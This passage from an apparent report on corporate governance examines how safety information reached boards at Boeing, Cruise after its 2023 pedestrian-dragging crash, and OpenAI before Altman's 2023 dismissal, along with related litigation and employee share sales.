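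Friedlander also thought the claim about the period before the Lion Air crash would have been very hard to prove. The shareholders would have had to show that a good-faith effort at oversight would have caught the MCAS defect in time. He considered the claim about the months between the crashes stronger, but it covered only the losses an earlier grounding would have prevented.

### What changed when the board had a reporting system

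On 5 January 2024, a panel called a door plug blew off a 737 MAX at 15,000 feet, causing minor injuries to eight people. Workers at Boeing's factory had removed four bolts for a repair and had neither put them back nor recorded their removal.

By then Boeing's reporting to directors had changed greatly. Zurn found that safety came up at every board meeting, and that the safety committee met at least 23 times between January 2022 and July 2024. Reports of serious incidents were supposed to reach the directors within 24 hours or as soon as practicable. The committee met within a day of the door plug accident, whereas after the Lion Air crash an optional telephone call had taken 25 days to arrange.

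Shareholders sued again, and Zurn dismissed the case in August 2026. They had filled 95 pages with warnings from board reports, but she decided that these mostly described general manufacturing risks and management's efforts to reduce them. The shareholders also alleged that directors put profit before safety by approving an unsafe production schedule. According to Skadden's *Delaware Court of Chancery Dismisses Caremark Board Oversight Claim Against Boeing* (2026), the court pointed out that the board had agreed to slow production to protect quality and safety.

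In 2022 and 2023 directors learned that the FAA had sent Boeing letters of investigation and formal notices. The shareholders argued that these should have alerted the board that records of removed parts were missing, the same kind of failure as in the door plug accident. Zurn rejected the argument because the shareholders had not shown that directors knew what the notices were about. A vague report can therefore protect directors as well as managers, as long as the directors did not deliberately avoid learning more.

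Reassuring language also helped the defence. A 2023 report to directors said that efforts to stop workers wrongly certifying manufacturing steps had not yet produced meaningful improvement. But it described new training and other corrective work, and Zurn treated the wrongful certifications as a problem that management was handling rather than a warning that required the board to act.

CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Weil Gotshal Discusses Boeing Decision and Board Oversight of Product Safety Risks* (2021) emphasises that boards should document their oversight in records they can give to shareholders. This is sensible legal advice and would make another oversight gap like Boeing's easier to detect, but it also gives companies a reason to write board papers with a future lawsuit in mind.

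### Who could sue an AI developer's directors

Anthropic, OpenAI's for-profit company and Google's parent, Alphabet, are all Delaware corporations. Some developers are incorporated elsewhere. Microsoft is a Washington State company, and Elon Musk founded xAI in Nevada.

Shareholders have already taken the directors of one AI developer, Meta, to trial on an oversight claim, though it concerned privacy, not AI. They accused the directors of failing to make the company obey a 2012 privacy order from the Federal Trade Commission. The shareholders first sued in 2018, and the parties settled on the second day of the trial, in July 2025.

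A claim about AI safety would be strongest if directors had ignored evidence that the company was breaking the law, such as repeated reports of its agents entering other companies' servers. It would be weaker if they had approved a risky but legal release, because Delaware courts give directors wide freedom over business risks. Zurn relied on this distinction between illegal conduct and business risk in dismissing the door plug case. New AI safety laws would therefore also widen directors' oversight duty.

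Shareholders may now find it harder to get evidence than they did at Boeing. In March 2025 Delaware limited most shareholder demands for records to formal documents, such as minutes and papers prepared for the board. Emails like Muilenburg's are difficult to obtain if the company has kept proper minutes.

In a public benefit company, shareholders may also be able to sue directors for failing to weigh the company's stated purpose against shareholders' financial interests. A member of the public harmed by an AI system cannot bring this claim. The shareholders who sue must together own at least 2% of the shares or, in a listed company, the lesser of 2% and $2 million worth of shares. At Anthropic's offer price of $83, $2 million is about 24,100 shares. In an unlisted company worth $500 billion, they would need a combined stake of $10 billion. The threshold applies to claims about balancing purpose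 and profit, so a smaller shareholder should still be able to bring an ordinary oversight claim.

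## Cruise and the San Francisco pedestrian accident, 2023

Boeing's shareholders obtained the papers that went to its directors. For Cruise, a developer of driverless taxis, the public has a detailed account of what staff knew in the hours after a serious accident, but almost nothing about what they told the board.

General Motors (GM) bought Cruise in 2016 and owned about 79% of it by 2023. Cruise began charging for driverless rides in San Francisco in June 2022. Its main rival there was Waymo, which belongs to Google's parent, Alphabet. GM told investors in 2021 that Cruise could bring in $50 billion a year by 2030. Jin, Bensinger and Shepardson (2023), in *GM's Cruise suspends its employee equity program*, reported that Cruise had lost more than $8 billion since 2017 and that the $1.7 billion in cash it held at the end of September 2023 would last about nine months.

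In August 2023 California let Cruise and Waymo charge for driverless rides at all hours throughout San Francisco. Days later a Cruise car collided with a fire engine, and the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) asked Cruise to halve its fleet there. Cruise still hoped to expand, and the accident happened the night before the DMV's director was due at Cruise's offices on 3 October to discuss it.

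The fullest account is a report by the law firm Quinn Emanuel, which Cruise (2024) filed with a California regulator in January 2024. The firm reviewed more than 205,000 documents and interviewed 88 current and former employees and contractors. It interviewed no regulators, and its clients were Cruise and GM.

### From the collision to the briefings

At 9:29 pm on 2 October 2023, a Nissan with a human driver hit a woman who was crossing against a red light. The impact threw her in front of a Cruise car, which also hit her. The Nissan's driver fled. The Cruise car stopped briefly, but its software had misclassified the collision as a side impact, and the car was designed to pull over after a side impact. It drove on for about 20 feet, at up to 7.7 miles per hour, with the woman underneath.

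Exponent, an engineering firm that Cruise hired, concluded that a reasonable human driver would probably have hit the pedestrian too, but that an attentive driver would have noticed the impact and would not have driven on without checking.

Luu, in a set of notes on the investigation, transcribes its timeline, from which most of these entries come.

| Time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 9:32 pm | The car sends Cruise a 14-second video that ends before the dragging. |
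| 10:17 pm | Contractors are at the scene. One photographs a trail of blood showing that the car had moved. |
| 12:53 am | Cruise publishes a statement saying that the Nissan caused the accident. |
| 2:14 am | A 45-second video showing the dragging becomes available, but nobody at Cruise gets an alert. |
| 3:45 am | Matt Wood, the director of systems integrity, tells a chat channel of 77 staff that the car drove on after the collision. He tells a colleague he believes the woman was underneath. |
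| 6:00 am | More than 100 staff join a crisis meeting at which they discuss the dragging. |
| 6:28 am | A link to the full video appears in the chat channel. |
| 6:45 am | Senior leaders discuss the dragging and decide not to change the public statement. |
| 10:05 am | Cruise briefs the mayor's office. |
| 10:30 am | Cruise briefs the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety regulator. |
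| 11:30 am | Cruise briefs the DMV and the California Highway Patrol. |
| 12:40 pm | Engineers show senior leaders a chart of the car's movements and ask whether to ground the fleet. |
| 1:40 pm | Cruise sends NHTSA the full video. |
| 2:37 pm | Cruise files a written report with NHTSA that omits the dragging. |
| 3:30 pm | Cruise briefs the city's transport, police and fire officials. |

Some people may have known about the dragging before Wood posted his message. The contractor who took the photographs said he had some understanding of it that night. The photographs were in Cruise's incident database by 2:23 am, and more than 100 employees opened the database from 5:11 am onwards, though its records do not show who looked at them. Cruise waited more than a week to interview the remote operators in Arizona who had been monitoring the car. One recalled that "you could see and hear the bumps".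 Quinn Emanuel learned of these operators only after Cruise had laid off many of its staff. One then declined an interview and another did not reply, so their accounts remain untested.

Cruise escalated the matter internally fairly quickly after Wood posted. More than 100 employees had heard about the dragging before the company first briefed officials.

### What officials and reporters heard

Cruise planned to play the full video at the briefings and wait for questions. While preparing to brief NHTSA, Alicia Fenrick, the deputy general counsel, called the car's second movement the "biggest issue candidly" and said that Cruise would need to explain it. Wood had an answer ready in case NHTSA asked about it.

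The video kept freezing or going blank because of Wood's home internet connection. At least two people at the NHTSA briefing also said that he paused it after the first impact, took questions and never restarted it. Nobody from Cruise mentioned the dragging, even when somebody remarked that the last thing you would want to do is move the car with a pedestrian underneath. Witnesses disagree about whether Wood or an NHTSA official said this first. Cruise staff later marked the prepared answer "[Not discussed]".

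The DMV says the video it saw ended when the car first stopped. Most of the Cruise staff who attended remember the full video playing, although one agrees with the DMV, and a forensic examination of Wood's computer was inconclusive. Both sides agree that Cruise did not tell the DMV about the dragging. Afterwards, Fenrick wrote to a colleague that her bigger concern was that no regulator had "really clued in" to the second movement. Cruise did not send the DMV a copy of the full video until 13 October.

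City officials saw the video without interruptions that afternoon, in a meeting with four Cruise employees, two of whom had never seen the full video before. The officials asked to see it again, noticed the movement at once and asked whether the car had moved with the woman underneath it. Cruise's staff said yes. The video was therefore clear enough to inform people who could see it properly, which makes Cruise's failure to check what the other officials had seen harder to excuse.

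Cruise told reporters less than it told any of the officials. Its communications staff had drafted a statement that the car "came to a complete stop immediately" after hitting the woman, not knowing that this was misleading. They kept giving it to reporters after the 6:45 am meeting, by which time senior members of the team did know. They also kept showing reporters a video that ended before the car dragged her. Aaron McLear, the vice-president for communications, wrote that Cruise had "no obligation to share anything with the press". On 6 October Forbes published a local politician's account of the dragging, apparently the first public report of it. Cruise had declined to answer the magazine's questions.

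The legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith considers this the worst part of the episode. In *On Cruise's Crash (and Quinn's Report)* (2024), he argues that at some point Cruise began to mislead the public intentionally, and that the investigators softened their conclusion about it.

### What reached senior leaders, GM and the directors

Kyle Vogt, Cruise's chief executive, knew of the dragging by the morning of 3 October. The first recorded message to him about the car's movement was milder than Wood's. At 6:25 am Gil West, the chief operating officer, told Vogt and five other leaders that the car had moved one or two vehicle lengths while looking for somewhere to pull over, but did not mention the woman underneath. Vogt replied by suggesting a simulation of what a Cruise car would have done in the Nissan's place, which he thought might be "quite powerful".

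The omission had little effect on what Vogt knew, because the leaders discussed the dragging at their meeting 20 minutes later. But Jeff Bleich, the chief legal officer, says he didn't know about the dragging when he went into the DMV briefing and learned about it around noon. Vogt and West heard the engineers' full analysis at 12:40 pm, two hours before Cruise filed the incomplete report with NHTSA. They decided not to ground the fleet, citing its overall safety record.

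In the investigation's account, GM mainly urged Cruise to disclose more. Around 1 November, after speaking to GM, Bleich asked to see Cruise's earlier reports to NHTSA and told staff to add the car's second movement to the next one. A Cruise lawyer thought this unnecessary because a separate recall notice would cover it. GM pressed again, and Cruise added a sentence saying that the car had pulled the woman forward. By then the dragging was public and the DMV had acted, so GM's advice does not show what it would have wanted on 3 October. Smith notes that the investigators give no names or quotations from these exchanges and do not describe GM's internal discussions.

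The investigation does not establish what information Cruise's directors received in the days after the accident, or when. Its report is addressed to the boards of Cruise and GM companies, and the lawyers briefed the Cruise and GM boards as they worked, but only after Cruise hired the firm on 25 October. Cruise's board included GM's chief executive, Mary Barra, and its top lawyer, Craig Glidden. Either may have heard about the dragging on the first morning or read about it in Forbes. The investigators' task was to examine what Cruise told regulators, so their silence about the directors doesn't mean nobody informed the board.

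### Poor judgement or commercial pressure

Quinn Emanuel blamed "poor leadership, mistakes in judgment, lack of coordination" and an "us versus them" attitude towards regulators, but found that the evidence did not establish an intention to mislead them. Welch (2024) reported in *GM admits to ‘numerous’ failings in Cruise robotaxi debacle* that GM accepted the criticism of Cruise's leaders. Blaming those leaders also suited GM, since many of them had already left.

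The main argument against a cover-up is that Cruise sent NHTSA the full video within hours and showed it to city officials who could easily talk to the DMV. The DMV says it did learn of the dragging from another agency. An organised plan to hide the dragging is therefore unlikely, though staff could still have hoped that a regulator would miss it. Two interviewees had heard that a participant in the DMV meeting spoke afterwards of having "dodged a bullet". Quinn Emanuel replied that relief after the meeting does not prove that anyone had intended to deceive.

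Plenty of evidence points to disorganisation. Cruise left its written reports to NHTSA largely to a paralegal, who said he did not know about the dragging when he drafted the first one. Before filing the second, he asked colleagues whether there were any updates, particularly on the pedestrian. One answered "Unfortunately no", meaning he had no news of her medical condition. The paralegal took this to mean there were no updates of any kind, and told NHTSA so.

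No one volunteered that the car had dragged the pedestrian in any of the four briefings on 3 October or in the first two written reports. Disorganisation alone does not explain this, because somebody would probably have mentioned the dragging by accident. Everyone was following a plan to show the video rather than describe it, which is one explanation. Another is that Cruise's leaders were preoccupied with their public image. Early news stories had blamed the Cruise car and left out the Nissan, and executives wrote that they were "under siege" and "drowning".

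The investigators connect that anxiety to Cruise's plans to expand in San Francisco, which depended on the DMV. This is reasonable evidence that commercial pressure affected what the executives paid attention to, but it doesn't show that anyone left out the dragging to protect revenue. Staff recorded that they didn't correct the press statement because editing it would damage Cruise's credibility and new details would start another round of news coverage. Quinn Emanuel quotes no message in which anyone gives competition with Waymo as a reason for silence.

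Luu, who writes about the technology industry, thinks Cruise was probably more open than most large technology companies would have been. If so, its managers may have been following ordinary industry habits in a business where regulators expected much more openness.

### The staff share sales

Cruise's employees also had money at stake. Although Cruise was not publicly listed, since 2022 they had been able to sell vested shares every quarter to GM and other investors. According to Bensinger and Jin, some staff shares vested on 15 October 2023, at a much higher valuation than the company could support a month later. The vesting date was 13 days after the accident and nine days before the DMV suspended Cruise's permit.

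On 16 November Vogt suspended employee share sales, telling staff that recent events had "materially changed the situation" since the last valuation. Some employees now faced large tax bills on shares they could not sell. Two days later Vogt apologised and promised a limited sale to help them pay. GM Authority (2023) reported that he then resigned.

An employee who understood the accident on 3 October therefore had a reason to want it kept quiet until the next share sale. But nearly everyone at Cruise had the same reason, including Wood, who told his colleagues about the dragging in writing. Nothing in the investigation connects the share sales to what Cruise told regulators or directors. Silence also failed to protect the employees' shares, because one of the DMV's two grounds for suspending the permit was its complaint that Cruise had withheld information.

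### Penalties and the end of the robotaxi business

The DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permit on 24 October 2023. Within days Cruise stopped driverless operations everywhere, and in November it recalled the software in 950 cars. Eleven employees involved directly or indirectly in the briefings left, and in December the company cut 24% of its workforce.

The fines were small and came later. The California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates paid rides, accused Cruise of waiting 15 days to tell it that the car had dragged the pedestrian. Fortune (2024) reported that Cruise faced a possible fine of $1.5 million over the alleged cover-up and had offered to pay $75,000. The commission settled for $112,500 in June 2024. That September, Cruise agreed to pay NHTSA $1.5 million over its incomplete crash reports.

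In November 2024 Cruise admitted to federal prosecutors that it had submitted a false report to influence a federal investigation. It paid a $500,000 criminal fine under a deferred prosecution agreement, in which prosecutors drop a charge if the company keeps to certain terms. The admission weakens Quinn Emanuel's finding on intent, at least for the written report to NHTSA. But the company negotiated it to avoid a trial, and it does not establish which employee meant to mislead anyone or why.

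These three fines came to about $2.1 million. Cruise lost $728 million in the third quarter of 2023, so the fines equalled less than seven hours of losses at that rate. Losing the permit cost far more, because Cruise could no longer run the service its growth depended on.

GM stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024, after spending more than $10 billion on Cruise. It cited the time and money needed to expand the service and the growing competition among robotaxi companies. GM then moved Cruise's technical work into its own driver-assistance programme.

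## What OpenAI's directors were told in 2022 and 2023

The Cruise investigators traced almost minute by minute what staff knew but said little about the directors. By contrast, former OpenAI directors have described, some under oath, what they did and did not hear from Sam Altman, the chief executive, in the year before they dismissed him. There is much less evidence of what Altman knew each time or why he said what he did.

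At the time, a nonprofit controlled OpenAI's commercial arm, and its directors had to put its mission of developing AI for the benefit of humanity ahead of investors' returns. Microsoft, the largest investor, had no seat on the board. In November 2022 the board had nine members, three of whom worked at the company: Altman, president Greg Brockman and chief scientist Ilya Sutskever. A year later the only outsiders left were Helen Toner, a researcher on AI policy; Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur; and Adam D'Angelo, the chief executive of the website Quora.

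On 17 November 2023, Sutskever and the three outside directors fired Altman, announcing that he had not been "consistently candid in his communications with the board". Within five days, after most of the staff had threatened to leave, they agreed to take him back. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board.

Much of the detail came out later. In March 2025, The Wall Street Journal published an excerpt from a book by its reporter Keach Hagey, who had interviewed dozens of insiders. *Musk v. Altman* went to trial in the spring of 2026. Elon Musk, a co-founder of OpenAI who left its board in 2018, accused the company of betraying its nonprofit purpose, and his lawyers used the directors' complaints to attack Altman's honesty. Musk had also founded a competitor, xAI, and OpenAI argued that his suit was mainly an attempt to undermine a rival, according to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies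 About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*. If so, competition between AI companies helped bring these disputes into the open.

### The launch of ChatGPT

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. Toner said on a podcast in May 2024 that the board had no advance notice and learned of the launch on Twitter. She repeated this under oath in a video deposition that the jury watched in May 2026. According to live court reports by Robertson, Lopatto and Field (2026), she said she had seen screenshots on Twitter and wasn't surprised, because she was "used to the board not being very informed about things". She concluded that Altman was not motivated to help the directors oversee the company.

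Shivon Zilis, another outside director at the time of the launch, similarly testified that the "entire board" had voiced extreme concern that something so big had happened without any communication to them. Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos,' distrust* dates this concern to before the release, but directors who didn't know about the launch can only have complained afterwards. Zilis is a less independent witness than Toner, because she works for Musk's company Neuralink and is the mother of four of his children. Robertson and colleagues also noticed that her answers in court often differed slightly from her deposition.

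Toner and Zilis describe a failure to tell the outside directors. "The entire board" cannot be literally true, because Altman, Brockman and Sutskever were also directors, and they were running the company that launched the product.

OpenAI's reply is mostly that the launch seemed minor at the time. Bret Taylor and Larry Summers, who joined the board when Altman returned, answered Toner in The Economist in May 2024. They wrote that OpenAI had released ChatGPT as a research project to learn how useful its models were in conversation, and that the underlying model, GPT-3.5, had already been available for more than eight months. Altman said the same week that he disagreed significantly with Toner's recollection. He said OpenAI had talked a lot with its board about a release plan and had thought of ChatGPT as a low-key research preview. The two accounts could both be true if the directors had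 discussed a general plan but nobody told them that a chatbot was coming out that week.

Independent reporting supports the view that OpenAI expected little from ChatGPT's launch. Karen Hao and Charlie Warzel reported in The Atlantic in November 2023 that employees had bet on how many people would use ChatGPT in its first week, and that the highest guess was 100,000. It reached a million users in five days. A manager who expected 100,000 users might not have thought the launch important enough to tell the board about.

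The best evidence of competitive pressure comes from the same article. Hao and Warzel wrote that OpenAI's leaders ordered the launch within weeks after hearing rumours that Anthropic was developing a chatbot. The rumours explain why the leaders hurried better than they explain why they didn't tell the board, because a message to six outside directors would not have delayed the launch unless one of them objected.

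News of the launch was also mainly business information. It was relevant to safety because a free chat window gave far more people access to the model than the paid service for software developers had, and they could misuse it in ways OpenAI had not seen. Toner and Zilis complained about being left out, but neither said that managers had hidden a known danger.

### The GPT-4 features

The episode most relevant to safety reporting involved the Deployment Safety Board, a joint OpenAI and Microsoft body that reviewed certain releases before launch. In the winter of 2022, according to Hagey, Altman told OpenAI's directors that this body had approved three "somewhat controversial" enhancements to GPT-4, the company's next major model. Toner asked for proof and found that only one of the three had been approved. *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, a summary of Hagey's excerpt, reports the same finding.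 Business Today (2025), retelling the same excerpt, makes the much bigger claim that GPT-4 itself was released without full board approval.

Toner made a broader accusation in her 2024 podcast interview. She said Altman had given the directors inaccurate information on multiple occasions about the company's few formal safety processes, so they could not tell how well those processes worked.

If Hagey is right, the directors received a false assurance about safety, which is worse than receiving no information. Most directors would have had no reason to check it. Toner discovered it was false only because she asked to see the documents and the Deployment Safety Board had apparently kept clear enough records.

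It is less clear what Altman knew when he spoke. Someone may have told him that all three features had passed, or he may have mistaken a favourable discussion for approval. The review process was also still rough. According to Robertson and colleagues, Toner testified that there is no clear-cut way to test an AI model for safety, and that the safety board's methods became "somewhat less slapdash" over time.

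OpenAI had a commercial interest in the features because it was preparing to sell access to GPT-4, which it released in March 2023. But Hagey's account of the false assurance does not show that Altman gave it to protect the launch.

### The test in India

At about the same time, Microsoft tested GPT-4 on users in India without the Deployment Safety Board's approval, and nobody told OpenAI's directors. Windows Central, based on Hagey's account, reports that an outside director learned of the test from an employee after a board meeting that Altman had attended. Hagey writes that the meeting lasted six hours and that neither Altman nor Brockman mentioned the missing approval.

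Microsoft has partly confirmed this. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, described the test to The New York Times in June 2024. Microsoft first disputed his account, then confirmed that it had released an early version of its Bing chatbot in India without the safety board's review.

The test counts as a safety incident because a required check failed, even if nobody was harmed. TechCrunch's *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope* reports that Rosie Campbell, who had worked on safety policy at OpenAI, discussed the test at the trial but considered its risk limited. OpenAI's lawyers also got her to agree that, in her "speculative opinion", the company's approach to safety was better than xAI's. TechCrunch nevertheless counts the test among the warning signs that led the directors to dismiss Altman. A director might reasonably worry less about this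 one model than about a partner that could skip the review and a chief executive who would not mention it during a long meeting.

Staff at Microsoft and at least one employee at OpenAI knew about the missing approval before the directors did. Hagey's account implies that Altman and Brockman also knew by the time of the meeting, but the published reporting includes no messages or meeting minutes that prove it.

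Both companies had commercial reasons to avoid a dispute. In January 2023 Microsoft announced another multibillion-dollar investment in OpenAI. It also wanted to use GPT-4 to win search business from Google, and it announced the new Bing in February. Altman therefore had good reason that winter not to tell his directors that Microsoft had broken the rules, but the timing is the only evidence that this is why he didn't. He could also have kept quiet because he disliked awkward conversations.

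### The Startup Fund

The OpenAI Startup Fund invests in young AI companies. Hagey reports that in the summer of 2023 an outside director overheard someone at a dinner party complaining that the fund's profits weren't going to OpenAI's investors. The directors began asking questions. According to Futurism's *Trial by Fire*, which also draws on Hagey, they needed months to learn that Altman himself owned the $175 million fund.

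OpenAI's executives first said the fund was in Altman's name for tax reasons. They later said this had been the quickest way to start the fund and that the arrangement was temporary. The company says Altman earned no fees or profits from the fund. He gave up control of it in March 2024.

Altman legally owned the fund. Toner complains that he had not told the directors this, although he presented himself to them as having no financial interest in OpenAI. His defenders can argue that owning the fund without profiting from it is not a financial interest. Still, whoever controls an investment fund chooses which start-ups get money, and a board would normally want to know that its chief executive has that power.

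This was business information and had no bearing on whether a model was dangerous. Zilis described a similar worry about a possible deal with Helion, a nuclear energy company in which Altman and Brockman had invested. She testified that the idea of betting on such a speculative technology "felt super out of left field". Both cases concern a chief executive's possible conflicts of interest, which could also arise at a company under no pressure from rivals. The fund mattered to safety oversight mainly because it gave the directors another reason to doubt what Altman told them on any subject.

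### GPT-4 Turbo

OpenAI announced GPT-4 Turbo, a cheaper and faster version of its best model, on 6 November 2023, 11 days before the board dismissed Altman. The dispute is over whether Altman misreported legal advice so that OpenAI could skip the Deployment Safety Board's review of the model.

Mira Murati, then OpenAI's chief technology officer, gave the most direct evidence. In a deposition shown at the trial, she said Altman had told her that the legal department had decided a new model did not need the safety board's review. When asked whether he had been telling the truth, she said no (Peters, 2026, *Mira Murati tells the court that she couldn’t trust Sam Altman’s words*). Peters describes this as testimony that Altman lied, while Futurism's *Under Oath* says only that he told her something incorrect. The milder wording is safer because people misremember or misunderstand what lawyers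 tell them.

Sutskever had already made the accusation in a memo to the outside directors, which named the lawyer as Jason Kwon. When a lawyer for OpenAI questioned him about it in October 2025, he said that all the screenshots in that part of the memo came from Murati, that he had not spoken to Kwon, and that he did not know whether GPT-4 Turbo had gone through the review or whether Altman had wanted it to. He still stood by his view of Altman, but said he had learned "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge".

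Murati's sworn account therefore still comes from a single witness, and Sutskever's memo adds little independent support. The allegedly false statement was made to her rather than to the board, so it would not have misled the directors directly. If it was false, though, it could have kept a model from a review whose results they might later have asked to see.

Altman may have had a commercial motive, since OpenAI presented GPT-4 Turbo at its first conference for software developers and a late review could have spoiled the announcement. Murati's answer concerns whether his statement was true and does not establish why he made it. The blogger thezvi strongly supports the dismissal, but in *OpenAI #12* he writes that exempting this kind of update from review would not have been unreasonable. He objects to the alleged lie about the lawyer's opinion.

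### How the directors came to doubt Altman

The outside directors discovered most of these problems by luck or persistence. Toner asked for documents, an employee spoke up after a meeting, and a director overheard a stranger at a party. None of this information came through a regular system for reporting to the board, and slightly less curious directors might not have learned about the problems.

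Senior staff then approached the directors privately. Toner testified that the events leading to Altman's dismissal began when Sutskever contacted her with serious concerns about him. Sutskever had considered removing Altman for at least a year, but waited until most of the directors were no longer, in his words, "obviously friendly with Sam". Three outside directors left during 2023, which gave him that opportunity.

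Sutskever discussed his concerns with the outside directors, and they asked for evidence. He thought D'Angelo was probably the one who had asked for screenshots. In response, he wrote a 52-page memo accusing Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying" and of setting executives against one another. He sent it by disappearing email because he feared a leak. He kept it from Altman because he thought that if Altman learned of the discussions about his conduct, he "would just find a way to make them disappear".

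Murati supplied much of the material. She testified that Altman had undermined her and pitted executives against each other. According to thezvi's summary of Hagey's reporting, she had raised her complaints with Altman first, and he responded by bringing the head of human resources to their private meetings until she said she would not share her feedback with the board. If this is accurate, it is one of the few examples in the affair of a chief executive appearing to obstruct information from reaching the directors. However, the feedback was about his management style, and thezvi does not connect it to a safety problem.

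A dispute over a paper Toner co-wrote in October 2023 made matters worse. The paper compared OpenAI's safety practices unfavourably with Anthropic's, and Altman thought a director should not publish such criticism. Hagey reports that Altman then told Sutskever that McCauley wanted Toner off the board, though McCauley had not said so. Altman later apologised for how he had handled his dispute with a former director, but he didn't accept that he had lied. Sutskever testified that he too had thought the paper was close to inappropriate for a director and had at one point supported asking Toner to leave.

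The reaction to the paper is also a small example of race dynamics at board level. Toner publicly praised a competitor's caution, and OpenAI's chief executive treated this as harm to the company. OpenAI's lawyer later asked Sutskever about Toner's past association with Open Philanthropy, a foundation with personal links to Anthropic's leaders. Sutskever testified that the directors discussed a merger with Anthropic the weekend after the dismissal, and that he recalled Toner as the most supportive. OpenAI's side can therefore argue that some directors favoured a competitor, but the merger talks came after the dismissal, so they are poor evidence of why the directors acted.

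Sutskever took his complaints to the directors even though he worked at OpenAI and had a financial stake in it. This does not fit the idea that staff with shares stay silent to protect them. He testified that he was not worried about losing his equity that weekend. But he had a grievance of his own. According to thezvi's summary, Altman had promised both him and another researcher, Jakub Pachocki, that they could direct the company's research.

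The directors relied on Sutskever and Murati, so they had replaced one set of insiders with another. Sutskever's memo suggested several people they might interview, but he did not know whether anyone had interviewed them. He now thinks the process was rushed because the board was inexperienced. Murati, who had supplied the evidence, testified that the directors "had not followed a process that could be trusted". She wanted Altman back because she thought OpenAI might otherwise fall apart, but she said the problems with him continued after he returned.

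### The WilmerHale review

The new board asked the law firm WilmerHale to investigate, under a special committee of Taylor and Summers. The firm interviewed dozens of people, including members of the old board, and reviewed more than 30,000 documents. In March 2024 OpenAI published a summary but not the full report.

WilmerHale found that the directors had dismissed Altman because of a breakdown in trust, and that their decision "did not arise out of concerns regarding product safety or security", the pace of development, OpenAI's finances or its statements to investors and customers. It concluded that the directors had acted within their discretion, but that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal". It also found that they had acted quickly, without a full inquiry or letting Altman answer their concerns.

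In The Economist, Taylor and Summers relied heavily on these findings and rejected the former directors' claims. They wrote that they had found Altman highly forthcoming in six months of almost daily contact with the company. They thought the review had already examined Toner's complaints thoroughly.

This is a substantial defence, and it undermines the popular story that the directors dismissed Altman because they had discovered a dangerous model. Toner's testimony also undermines that story. She attributed the decision to a "pattern of behavior" involving honesty and candour, not to any single act. Even thezvi, who has little sympathy for Altman, insists that the directors dismissed him for ordinary misconduct as a chief executive and not over AI safety.

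But the review's finding is about the directors' reasons. They could have lost trust in Altman partly because he misdescribed a safety review, even if they didn't think GPT-4 itself was unsafe. The published summary doesn't settle whether he told them that three features had passed when only one had, and it doesn't cover the test in India. Zilis testified that her biggest worry about the aftermath was that the firm did not tell the public what had really happened. *An OA update*, a forum comment that relies partly on hearsay, says that the investigators offered witnesses no confidentiality and focused narrowly on the dismissal. But Sutskever, whom the firm interviewed, said he had no reason to doubt the independence of Taylor or Summers.

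Toner and McCauley had drawn a much broader lesson in The Economist a few days before Taylor and Summers replied. They wrote that Altman's behaviour had undermined the board's oversight of key decisions and internal safety protocols, and that self-governance "cannot reliably withstand the pressure of profit incentives". Their account of his behaviour is more convincing than their view that profit incentives explain it. Altman held no equity in OpenAI at the time, so a higher share price would not have enriched him directly. He still had reasons to want fast releases, because OpenAI needed investors' money and he wanted it to stay ahead. But the desire for control that Adams and Ferreira describe in chief executives facing a strict board could explain most of what the directors alleged. Commercial pressure is easier to see in the days after the dismissal, when employees were waiting for a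 large share sale, than in Altman's earlier dealings with the board.

### How the trial ended

Fortune (2026) reported that jurors heard from both Toner and McCauley. Sutskever confirmed in court that he had gathered evidence of Altman's dishonesty at the directors' request. Bloomberg Government reported that Musk's lawyer asked Altman whether the jury should believe him, and then whether people he had done business with had called him deceptive and a liar. Altman replied, "I have heard people say that."

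On 18 May 2026, after three weeks of testimony and about two hours of deliberation, the nine jurors unanimously found that Musk had sued too late. They did not rule on the merits of his complaint, according to Goldman (2026), in *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI*. The jury was advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers accepted its finding and dismissed the case, saying that a substantial amount of evidence supported the finding, Michigan Public (2026) reported. PBS reported that Musk promised to appeal.

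OpenAI's victory therefore did not settle whether the testimony that Altman had misled the directors was true. Even a verdict on the merits might not have settled it. Musk claimed that OpenAI had abandoned its nonprofit purpose, and a jury could have ruled on that claim without deciding what Altman said about three features of GPT-4.

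## Employee shares at OpenAI, 2023 and 2024

When OpenAI's directors dismissed Altman on 17 November 2023, investors were about to buy employees' shares at a price that valued the company at about $86 billion. The dismissal put the sale at risk, and within three days nearly every employee had threatened to leave unless the directors resigned. Six months later, journalists revealed that OpenAI had been using employees' shares to stop them criticising the company after they left.

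### How profit units became cash

At the time, OpenAI gave its staff profit participation units instead of ordinary shares. These units entitled the holder to a capped part of future profits and carried no voting rights. Vox reported that equity of this kind often made up most of what an employee expected to earn.

OpenAI's *Amended and Restated Limited Liability Company Agreement of Aestas, LLC* (2023), which governed a holding company for the units, warned that the company might never make a profit and could spend all its cash flow on research. Employees who wanted cash therefore had to sell their units, which usually meant waiting for a tender offer. OpenAI decided when to hold one and, under its agreements, who could take part.

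Suppose an employee has vested units worth $2 million at the $86 billion valuation and plans to sell half. If the sale goes ahead, she receives $1 million before tax and keeps $1 million in units, but if it fails, she receives no cash and must guess what her units are worth. A sale earlier in 2023 had valued OpenAI at about $29 billion. At that price all her units would be worth about $670,000, and if the company collapsed they would be worth nothing.

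A failed sale could also have made her richer. In October 2025 staff sold shares at a valuation of $500 billion. At that valuation, the half she had wanted to sell would have been worth about $5.8 million, ignoring the effect of new shares issued in between. But nobody could have known this in 2023, and most people would prefer $1 million in cash to a small chance of several times as much.

### The letter to the board

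The sale was in its final stages, and the buyers, led by the investment firm Thrive Capital, expected to complete it as soon as December. By the day after the dismissal, three former employees who had planned to sell expected the sale to fail or the price to drop, according to *OpenAI's $86 Billion Share Sale in Jeopardy Following Altman Firing* (The Information, 2023). That night, The Information added that the sale appeared safe because staff were working to bring Altman back.

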